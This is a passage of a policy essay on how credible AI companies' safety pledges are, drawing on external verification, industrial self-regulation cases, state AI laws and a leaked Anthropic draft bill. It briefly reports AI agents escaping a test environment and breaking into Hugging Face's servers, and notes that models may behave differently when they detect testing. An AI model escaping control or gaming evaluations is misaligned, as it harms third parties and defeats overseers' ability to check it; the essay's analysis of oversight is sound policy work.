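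Anthropic claimed that the old penalty discouraged candour, and the company did make a declaration once doing so no longer threatened to stop it. But securities law may explain the declaration just as well, since a company that hides a material fact from investors risks lawsuits. Zinner found no separate announcement outside the filing.

Anthropic replaced its pause commitment with Risk Reports and a Roadmap of safety goals, but neither specifies what finding would make the company stop. The Risk Reports, published in February and August, do give outsiders specific claims to dispute, as METR did in its criticism of the August report. Anthropic has also met some of its Roadmap goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early, though it judged that result itself.

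On balance, the company seems to have meant its promise in 2023, worded it more strongly than its own expectations justified, and withdrawn it fairly openly when the drawbacks of keeping it became clear. That is better than making the promise as a trick, but a regulator who relied on the pause loses it either way. In November, the company told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the research threshold. Under its current policy, those implications include outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model past the threshold. They include a delay only if the company has a clear lead or all its close competitors are careful too.

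## External verification

Under its current policy, Anthropic decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the company has met its own safety goals. Outsiders who doubt these judgments need a way to check them. External verification means that people whom the firm does not control, and who have enough access to find a breach, check whether it is keeping its pledge. An independent auditor who reads only press releases doesn't qualify, and neither does a well-informed employee whom the firm can dismiss.

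### Four levels of verification

Suppose Calder, the fictional solvent maker, promises to keep the vapour in its workshops below a stated limit. Outsiders could check whether it keeps that promise in four ways.

| Level | What the outsider does | Breaches it could find | Breaches it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading disclosures | Reads the vapour measurements that Calder publishes | Missing or late reports, published readings above the limit | Anything Calder leaves out or misstates |
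| Checking records | Compares the published figures with the original logs | Skipped measurements, high readings that Calder did not publish | Logs that staff falsified as they wrote them |
| Repeating tests | Measures the vapour with separate instruments | False logs, faulty equipment | High levels that occur only when nobody is testing |
| Inspecting without notice | Arrives unannounced and chooses where to measure | Bad practice that staff would hide before a planned visit | Breaches on other days |

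Surprise visits matter a great deal when a firm can prepare for inspectors. If Calder exceeds the limit on one working day in five, but runs extra fans whenever it expects an inspector, announced visits will never find a breach. Four surprise visits a year would have a 59 per cent chance of finding at least one breach, and twelve would have a 93 per cent chance.

Some promises are better checked through records than through a surprise visit. An inspector visiting OpenAI's offices in 2023 could not have seen whether the Superalignment team was getting its promised 20 per cent of computing power. Records of chip use would have been much better evidence.

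Outsiders also have to decide whether to check that a company kept its promise or whether the hazard has decreased. If Calder promises to install fans, an inspector can confirm that they are running, but somebody has to test the workers to learn whether fewer are falling ill, because the solvent might also enter through their skin. Illness may also fall because Calder has few orders, even while the fans are still in their boxes. A regulator should check the fans when deciding whether to trust Calder's next promise, and the workers' health when deciding whether to tighten the limit.

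### TEPCO's inspection records

In August 2002 Japan's nuclear safety agency announced that TEPCO appeared to have falsified inspection and repair records in the late 1980s and the 1990s. The 29 suspected cases involved 13 reactors at three plants, including Fukushima Daiichi. In some cases, staff had found cracks or signs of cracks in parts such as the core shroud, a steel cylinder around the fuel, and left them out of the records.

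TEPCO carried out these inspections itself, and the government relied on the company's documents, which would not reveal a crack that nobody had recorded. The deception came to light because Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected one of the reactors for the American manufacturer General Electric, wrote to the Japanese government in 2000. The investigation took two years, during which officials revealed Sugaoka's identity to TEPCO. That disclosure may have discouraged the company's employees from coming forward.

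TEPCO also deceived the government during official leak tests. In 1991 and 1992, staff at Fukushima Daiichi pumped air into a reactor's containment vessel so that it seemed to leak less than it did. The measurement was real, but TEPCO controlled the equipment and had time to prepare. An inspector who brought separate instruments and checked every air line would have had a better chance of noticing.

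The agency judged that the unreported cracks posed no immediate danger, so TEPCO's dishonesty was probably much more serious than the added danger. But the agency could judge this only after seeing the real findings. TEPCO's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks.

Sugaoka knew about the damage because he worked for a contractor, and General Electric later cooperated with the investigation. A firm finds it harder to falsify a record when someone else has a copy. A pledge is therefore easier to verify if contractors, laboratories or suppliers must keep their own results and show them to the regulator on request.

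### The cigarette tar test

The US Federal Trade Commission used its own laboratory when it began rating the tar in cigarettes in 1967, so it did not have to trust the manufacturers. A machine drew a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length, and the laboratory measured the tar caught by a filter. In 1970 the main manufacturers agreed to print the ratings in their advertisements, which averted a compulsory rule. They kept that promise, and the ratings accurately reflected what the machine collected.

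People smoke differently from the machine. Smokers who switch to a weaker brand tend to take larger, more frequent puffs because they want the nicotine they are used to. Many low-tar cigarettes also had tiny holes in the filter that diluted the smoke with air. The machine left the holes open, but smokers often covered them with their lips or fingers. Someone who takes a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds draws about three times as much per minute as the machine did, even without covering any holes.

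The average machine-measured tar rating of American cigarettes fell from about 37 milligrams in the 1950s to about 12 in the 1990s. In 2001 a review for the National Cancer Institute found no sign that half a century of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. The FTC had said from the start that its test did not measure what any person inhaled, but it did not withdraw its support for the ratings until 2008.

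Regulators could have tested smokers much earlier by measuring nicotine by-products in their blood or saliva. This would have been slower and more expensive than testing cigarettes on a machine, but it would have measured the hazard much more directly. Philip Morris had already tested smokers in 1975 and found that people smoking Marlboro Lights took in about as much smoke as people smoking ordinary Marlboros.

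The tar test was independent and repeatable, and its results were public. But it measured the wrong thing, in a fixed way that cigarette manufacturers could design around. AI developers can likewise design around a safety test if they know which questions it contains. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

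- test their models for dangers, with help from outsiders
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can do and where they fail
- study risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change.

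The White House set up no system for monitoring companies' voluntary commitments, so Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company. For each indicator, two scorers separately looked for evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They backed each score with a source and a quotation. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

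In the version published in the proceedings of a 2025 conference, the companies scored as follows:

| Share of indicators met | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The conference version gives an average of 54 per cent in its abstract and 53.3 per cent in its results. The August 2025 preprint by Wang and colleagues gives 52 per cent, with slightly different scores for some companies. These differences are too small to affect the overall findings. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, had the six highest scores. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that joined in September.

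Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent according to the abstract. The results section of the conference version gives 22.9 per cent, which cannot be correct. Each of the 16 companies could earn three points, but eleven earned none and nobody earned all three, so together they earned at most 10 of 48 points, or 21 per cent. The preprint gives 16.7 per cent, which is consistent with those scores.

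A zero meant that the scorers had found insufficient public evidence, not that they had found a breach. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish what they were doing, and describing their defences in detail may help thieves. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they had little to protect. Still, at least one company earned each of the three points for security, which suggests that the others could have said more without revealing much that would help thieves.

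Suppose that half of all companies have good security, that 40 per cent of those publish evidence of it, and that 5 per cent of the rest publish evidence that looks just as good. A company that scores a point for publishing such evidence then has an 89 per cent chance of having good security, while one that scores zero still has a 39 per cent chance. These figures are invented, but a point is likely to be more informative than a zero wherever honest companies have reasons to stay quiet.

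A point can also overstate what a company has done. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta worked with child-safety groups and so earned the point for protecting children, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

OpenAI's first place shows how much a check on disclosures can miss. By the end of 2024, journalists had reported that the Superalignment team was short of computing power. The scorers had excluded press reports, so OpenAI still earned the point for advancing safety research, though it missed the one for empowering its trust and safety teams. The exclusion applied equally to all companies, but it also let them choose which evidence could count against them.

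Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and suggest a public progress report after six months. This would be a small burden for an honest company. It would also make silence more informative, because a company that promised to report and didn't would have broken a specific term.

Disclosure was still poor a year later, at least for AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey of 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents and no data from outside testing for 23. They disclosed much more about what the agents could do. Developers may have run some of these safety tests without publishing the results, but customers have no way to know.

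### Who tests frontier models now

Outside researchers sometimes check a developer's records. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), part of a lawsuit over government secrecy, the two groups reconstructed the attack from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and published their analysis on the same day as OpenAI's own report. METR's study of Anthropic later that year also drew on internal records. Both companies deserve some credit for letting outsiders in, but each chose which outsiders to admit and roughly what they would see.

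Governments can go further and run their own tests. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing centre, direct access to their models. Google and Microsoft were among the companies that made agreements with the US government in May 2026 (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*). Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with their developers.

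These arrangements depend on the developers' consent. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for compulsory testing, points out that companies can leave the American system at any time. It also says that the testing centre's $15 million budget is too small for reliable, systematic assessments. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. None of these bodies has a publicly known right to inspect a frontier developer without notice.

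A tester can be independent of the companies and still depend on politicians. The American centre belongs to the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its staff had begun answering informally to a White House office. This doesn't show that anyone has changed a test result, but it gives outsiders a reason to ask who could, especially when they can't read the results themselves.

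### The withheld testing framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing the most capable AI models (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "trusted partners", organisations that get early access. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

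The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, quotes an official saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The companies taking part could learn the details. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them.

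Protect Democracy requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued when the agencies did not produce it. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. It said it could not release even part of any record. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the records from the government's index. The framework is seven pages long, and 28 of the other records are messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access.

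The government withheld the framework partly on national security grounds, under an exemption that covers only properly classified information. An official had said in August that the framework was unclassified, so either somebody classified it afterwards or the government's claim is doubtful.

The secrecy could also affect testing abroad. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says it is unknown whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, Britain's testers could lose access because of a rule the public cannot read.

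Companies may also have joined the framework for reasons other than good faith. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner also wrote, argues that these steps made the framework voluntary in name only. The think tank often criticizes the administration, but the order of events supports its point. A company that submits a model because it fears a suspension may still get a good test, but its decision to submit is weak evidence of its sincerity.

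### Whether a secret check can make a pledge credible

An external check makes a pledge more credible only if outsiders have some idea of what problems it would have caught. A secret test can still protect people, for example if officials find that a model can break into hospital computers and persuade the developer to fix the flaw. A developer may also take its promises more seriously if it knows that capable people will examine the model.

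Suppose one new model in five is dangerous, and that government testers wrongly stop 5 per cent of the safe ones. If they catch 80 per cent of the dangerous models, a model that passes has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. If they catch 10 per cent, the chance is 19 per cent, barely below the 20 per cent before the test. People can't tell which figure is closer to the truth if they don't know what the testers look for or what happens when a model fails.

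The published order indicates only that the classified test concerns hacking. A company could pass it while breaking a promise about biological weapons or about keeping control of its models. If the company then advertised the government's review, many customers would probably assume that it covered those dangers too.

The government has some good reasons for secrecy. If it published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to pass them, and criminals might learn which weaknesses to look for. A list of trusted partners would show hackers who had early access to the most powerful models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could become targets. That is a reason to guard those details closely, and perhaps to collect fewer of them.

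These reasons justify hiding test questions, partners' names and technical findings. They are much less convincing for the basic rules, such as how a company submits a model, who decides the outcome and what happens after a bad result. Sports authorities publish the list of banned drugs and the penalties for using them, but keep the dates of surprise tests secret. Secrecy meant to stop developers from preparing for the test would need to withhold information from them, but the White House has told the companies how the system works and kept the rules from the public.

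Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an AI policy group, wrote to Trump with 27 other organisations, from Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen. They agreed that the government might need to withhold some passages of the framework, but asked it to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operation. They also worried that a system known only to the largest companies would put smaller developers at a disadvantage.

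The government could answer most of this by publishing a redacted framework and, each year, the number of models it tested, delayed and cleared, and the kinds of danger it tested for. This would not require naming a model or describing a weakness. If officials think even this would be dangerous, a judge can read the seven pages in private and decide whether the law allows them to stay secret. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the question by 6 November. Meanwhile, a developer's statement that its model has been through the federal process should count for only slightly more than a bare pledge.

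## Sanctions for breach and support for binding rules

An inspector who finds that a firm has broken its pledge changes little unless the firm then loses something. That loss is the sanction, and it can come from a court, an insurer, a business partner, other firms in the industry or customers. A firm that cares only about money will keep a promise when

C < q × F

where C is the cost of keeping it, q is the chance that somebody detects a breach, and F is the size of the sanction. Suppose Calder, the invented solvent maker, could save $10 million by running its workshops above the vapour limit it promised to respect. If inspectors have a one-in-five chance of catching it, the sanction has to exceed $50 million. If they have a four-in-five chance, $12.5 million is enough. With no sanction at all, even perfect inspection leaves a cynical firm free to break its word.

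A sincere firm would keep its promise without a sanction, but it benefits from one because the sanction discourages insincere firms from making the same promise and devaluing it.

### Clubs that cannot expel anyone

Many safety pledges come from trade associations, which write a code and let every member advertise that it complies. Suppose a clean firm would spend $1 million a year to meet the code and a dirty one $8 million. Membership is worth $3 million to the clean firm and $5 million to the dirty one, which faces a greater risk of lawsuits. If the association expels firms that ignore the code, only clean firms join. If it never expels anyone, dirty firms also join and get the $5 million benefit without spending anything to comply. Once customers notice, membership may be worth only $500,000, and the clean firm has no commercial reason to keep spending $1 million.

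Economists use "adverse selection" for the influx of dirty firms and "moral hazard" for members' neglect of the code after they join. Some scholars think a club can overcome both without formal penalties. Executives may feel ashamed to report poor results in front of their peers, members may come to share higher standards, and firms that want to improve can learn from the best.

### Responsible Care

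The American chemical industry provided a good test of the two views. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. Five years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets, so a company could satisfy the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper.

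Chief executives signed a yearly assessment of their own companies' progress. The association could expel persistent offenders, but a decade later it had not expelled anyone for failing to follow the codes. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical firms. They used the emissions reports that American factories must file with the government to follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

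Large firms, firms with well-known names, and firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After 1990, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, so they advised caution about claiming the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it helped. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme began.

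Firms choose whether to join, which makes such comparisons difficult. A company might join for advice because it is struggling to cut pollution, and would then look bad even if the advice was useful. To deal with this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, strict rules at a company's New Jersey plant lower the added cost of membership, because the company has to cut pollution there anyway. If the company joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nothing about that plant has changed.

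An early version of their analysis found no reduction in pollution on average, and increases of 7 to 9 per cent under some assumptions. The version they published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4 per cent a year across the sample, so the increase was equivalent to losing more than three years of progress.

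The method assumes that pressure on one plant does not affect pollution at another. It would make Responsible Care look better than it was if engineers in New Jersey passed their techniques on to a plant in Louisiana, and worse if the company moved its dirtiest production there. The estimates also changed considerably between versions, so the finding of no benefit is more reliable than the exact size of the harm.

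The industry's best reply is that its members' emissions fell substantially. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's own raw figures show toxic air pollution per employee falling by 11.8 per cent a year at members' plants during the 1990s, and by 2.6 per cent elsewhere. But members' plants differed from the others in size, technology and the regulations they faced, and much of that fall would probably have happened without the programme. The industry can also argue that members reported their emissions more carefully, and King and Lenox accept that this could have made them look dirtier.

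The programme also aimed to prevent accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), a companion study, estimated that membership cut the accident rate by about 69 per cent. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its staff, so managers have reason to use good advice on preventing one, but neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. A club without sanctions may therefore work fairly well where members already want the result, and badly where they would be paying to protect others.

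In 2002 the association began requiring outside auditors to certify members' management systems. This answered the complaint that companies were assessing themselves, and gave the association clearer grounds for acting against members that fell behind. But the auditors certify how a company manages safety and pollution, and a company with excellent procedures can still emit a great deal.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

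American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about it *Hostages of Each Other*, because an accident at any plant could ruin every company that owned a plant. In the presentation *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, former nuclear executive Wallace (2011) counts 100 planned plants that companies cancelled after Three Mile Island.

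Shared exposure does not fully explain INPO's strength, because chemical companies had it too. Their polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The larger difference was in what INPO could do to a member.

| | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 160 chemical companies out of some 1,500 | Every American utility with a nuclear plant |
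| What the standards cover | Management practices, with targets each company sets | How well the plant runs |
| Who checks | The company itself | INPO inspectors and staff from other utilities |
| What a poor performer faces | Embarrassment and offers of help | A low rating, dearer insurance, and complaints to its board |
| Regulator behind it | None that enforces the codes | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut a plant |

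The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its inspection reports confidential, which encourages plant staff to speak frankly but prevents the public from seeing the ratings. If managers do not respond, INPO goes to the company's directors. Insurers consider the rating when deciding whether to cover a plant and at what price. In an interview for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), Ho Nieh, chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), described INPO's inspections as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

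King and Lenox add that there were few utilities and that regulation limited competition between them. A utility could help another run its reactors better without losing customers to it.

### Peach Bottom, 1984–1988

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania tested these powers. INPO's president, Zack Pate, detailed the history of the case in a letter of 11 January 1988 to a committee of the utility's board. Austin (1988), one of the utility's executives, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

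INPO inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant the lowest of their five ratings, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that its standards were "unacceptably low". The rating rose by one step in late 1986. The NRC also had warnings. Its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) records that a government inspector saw an operator apparently asleep on duty in June 1985.

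In March 1987 the NRC learned that control room operators had been sleeping on duty, and on 31 March it ordered the utility to shut the plant down. According to Pate, the information came from General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to improve the operators' conduct. They had told the utility's managers first, without success. By then, INPO had known about serious problems at the plant for 27 months. Its inspections, low ratings and private meetings had not fixed them.

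INPO had more influence over the recovery. In August 1987 Pate told the board committee that the utility's plan might satisfy the NRC, but the improvements were "not likely to be sustained" because senior management had not changed. The NRC found the plan inadequate that October. In December an INPO manager read the utility's interviews with staff, who described video games, rubber-band fights and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

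In his January letter, Pate called this behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He observed that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters seemed to have suffered. INPO normally keeps its findings secret, but here it used exposure as a penalty by asking the chief executive to send the letter to the utility's insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. A commissioner of the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1988) wrote that INPO had also asked for public disclosure.

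Eight weeks after Pate's letter, the utility elected a new president and announced that its chief executive would retire in April, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988). The timing suggests that the letter mattered, but the utility also needed the NRC's permission to restart the plant and could not earn money from it until then. In a later assessment, the NRC attributed the company's eventual full response to "considerable prodding by the NRC and other outside organizations". INPO probably could not have forced out the chief executive of a utility whose plant was still running.

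### How much safety INPO produced

Wallace reports large improvements over INPO's first 30 years. A typical American plant produced 63 per cent of its maximum possible output in the 1980s and 91 per cent by 2011. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per plant to almost none, and workers' radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

The accident record also suggests a real improvement. By Wallace's count, American plants ran for about 400 reactor-years before Three Mile Island. Since then, roughly 100 reactors have run for 47 years without another such accident. Under any constant accident rate, the chance of at least one accident in the first period and none in the second would be at most about 3 per cent.

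INPO's contribution to these gains is much harder to measure. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. Some of the gain in output came from changes in ownership. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) linked the sale and consolidation of nuclear plants to a 10 per cent rise in operating performance. Camacho cites a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that credited INPO with fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full power. INPO probably helped, since it trained staff and spread lessons between plants, but researchers can't reliably measure its share because every utility joined, leaving no similar American plants outside it for comparison.

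Newer reactor companies are less eager to join INPO. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join within the year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled how it would oversee very small reactors. That is reasonable, because INPO developed its methods for large conventional plants. Most of these companies have never built a reactor, so they have yet to see the savings that older utilities associate with membership.

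Their absence matters more because the NRC plans to reduce inspections, partly on the grounds that the industry has a strong safety culture. That culture developed among INPO's members, and the NRC cannot assume that non-members share it.

Like the utilities, frontier AI developers are few, and a disaster at one would probably lead to rules for all of them. But they compete fiercely for customers and staff, so each has reasons to hide its methods from the others. No AI industry body is known to inspect its members, rate them for insurers and take complaints to their boards.

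### What the law attaches to an AI framework

Some American states have begun to create sanctions for breach. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties for the largest developers.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
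| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

California's law also requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, and forbids materially false statements about whether it is doing so. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

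These sums are small for the companies covered. The California and New York laws define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, or about $1.4 million a day. The maximum fine for one violation in California is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest of these companies. It would hardly affect a developer's decision about whether to delay a profitable model. A lawsuit could still do more damage than the fine, because internal documents would come out in court and customers would learn that the company had broken its word.

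A larger weakness is that under SB 53 the developer writes its own framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could remove a promise to pause without breaking the law. It can also keep its more ambitious promises in another document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

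Companies may promise less if they face penalties for breaking promises they wrote themselves. Legislators could avoid this by setting a minimum that every framework must contain, including at least one finding that would oblige the developer to stop.

The Federal Trade Commission can also act against some broken pledges under the federal law on unfair or deceptive business practices, which include claims that mislead customers about something important to them. It would have an easy case against a developer that advertised outside testing of every model when some had received none. A broken promise about future conduct is harder to prove deceptive, because the company may have intended to keep it at the time.

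The commission's powers are also better suited to protecting customers than bystanders. If a criminal uses an AI model to harm someone, the victim may never have read the developer's promises, let alone relied on them. For a company's first offence of this kind, the commission usually obtains an order to stop, and can seek fines if the company breaks it.

### Pledges that keep a law away

A law can require every company to do what one firm has pledged, so a firm that intends to keep its pledge should often support such a law, while a firm that only wants to delay has good reason to oppose it. DuPont lobbied against limits on CFCs while its promise to stop making them still stood, which is the kind of conduct this test is meant to detect.

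In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled how voluntary restraint can prevent a law. Firms first choose how much to cut their pollution. Citizens then decide whether to spend money and effort organising to demand a law. If they do, they and the firms compete to influence the legislature.

Suppose residents could win a law that cuts emissions by 60 per cent. They value each percentage point of reduction at $1 million, and the campaign would cost them $20 million, so winning would leave them $40 million better off. If the firms cut emissions by 40 per cent first, the law would add only another 20 points, worth $20 million. That equals the cost of the campaign, so the residents have no reason to start one. They are as well off as if they had campaigned and won, and the firms have avoided the last 20 points of cuts.

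Under these conditions, it can suit everyone for firms to restrain themselves enough to prevent a law. Maxwell and his colleagues also found some evidence that firms behave this way. Toxic emissions fell faster in American states where more people belonged to environmental groups, as one would expect if firms were trying to prevent a campaign.

In the model, though, the firms have already cut pollution when the residents decide, whereas a safety pledge only promises future action. If the residents believe a promise to cut pollution and don't campaign for a law, and the firms then break it, the residents get neither the law nor the cleaner air. They would have to pay for a new campaign to recover their position.

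The firms can also offer less when campaigning is expensive. If it costs $50 million to win a law, a 10 per cent cut is enough to dissuade the residents from campaigning. An industry can therefore gain by moving the contest somewhere more expensive. A federal statute that overrides state AI laws does this, because campaigners who want stricter rules must then win them in Congress instead of in California or New York.

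### What AI developers asked Congress for in 2026

In early June 2026, members of Congress released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would require audits of the leading developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Days later, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Sunil's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). A company trying to delay regulation would have been reluctant to take this position, because it would leave the state laws in force if Congress did nothing.

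In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. On 16 October, *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the danger also had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency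 could suspend a model.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer developers the easiest audit. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but would not be instructed to weigh the harm of leaving it available. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Both bills would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Anthropic's would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

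Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. The draft would also have bound Anthropic more tightly than the company's own policy in at least one respect, by requiring evaluators to report an imminent danger to the government within 72 hours. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only in limited circumstances.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that congressional offices had asked what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted. He also promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which he called "not precise enough". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what the bill contains. A first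 offer tends to set the starting point for negotiation, so a company that wanted strong rules would normally begin with them.

The draft makes most sense if Anthropic wanted both some regulation and protection from the government. Four months earlier, the Commerce Department had used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 without first getting a judge's approval. Anthropic could sincerely believe that officials might abuse such a power, for instance by punishing a company that had refused a military contract. A court hearing is a fair remedy for that, but that worry does not explain why evaluators should certify themselves.

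The leaked draft is more informative than Anthropic's public statements because the company did not write it for the public. It is therefore moderate evidence that Anthropic's support for regulation weakens when the rules would let officials stop its own models. It is weak evidence that the company wants no regulation, since a company with that aim could have sent Congress nothing.

Amodei has since publicly called for stronger measures. On 1 December, Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei had again asked Congress to regulate all frontier developers, and that his proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. A revised bill would show whether Anthropic is prepared to put those measures into legal language, including terms that let the government act quickly against Anthropic.

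### Sincere opposition and self-serving support

A company can oppose a safety bill in good faith because the bill is badly written. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and face lawsuits if they neglected those plans. Anthropic objected to early versions that let the state sue before any harm had occurred. After amendments, it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should regulate these risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

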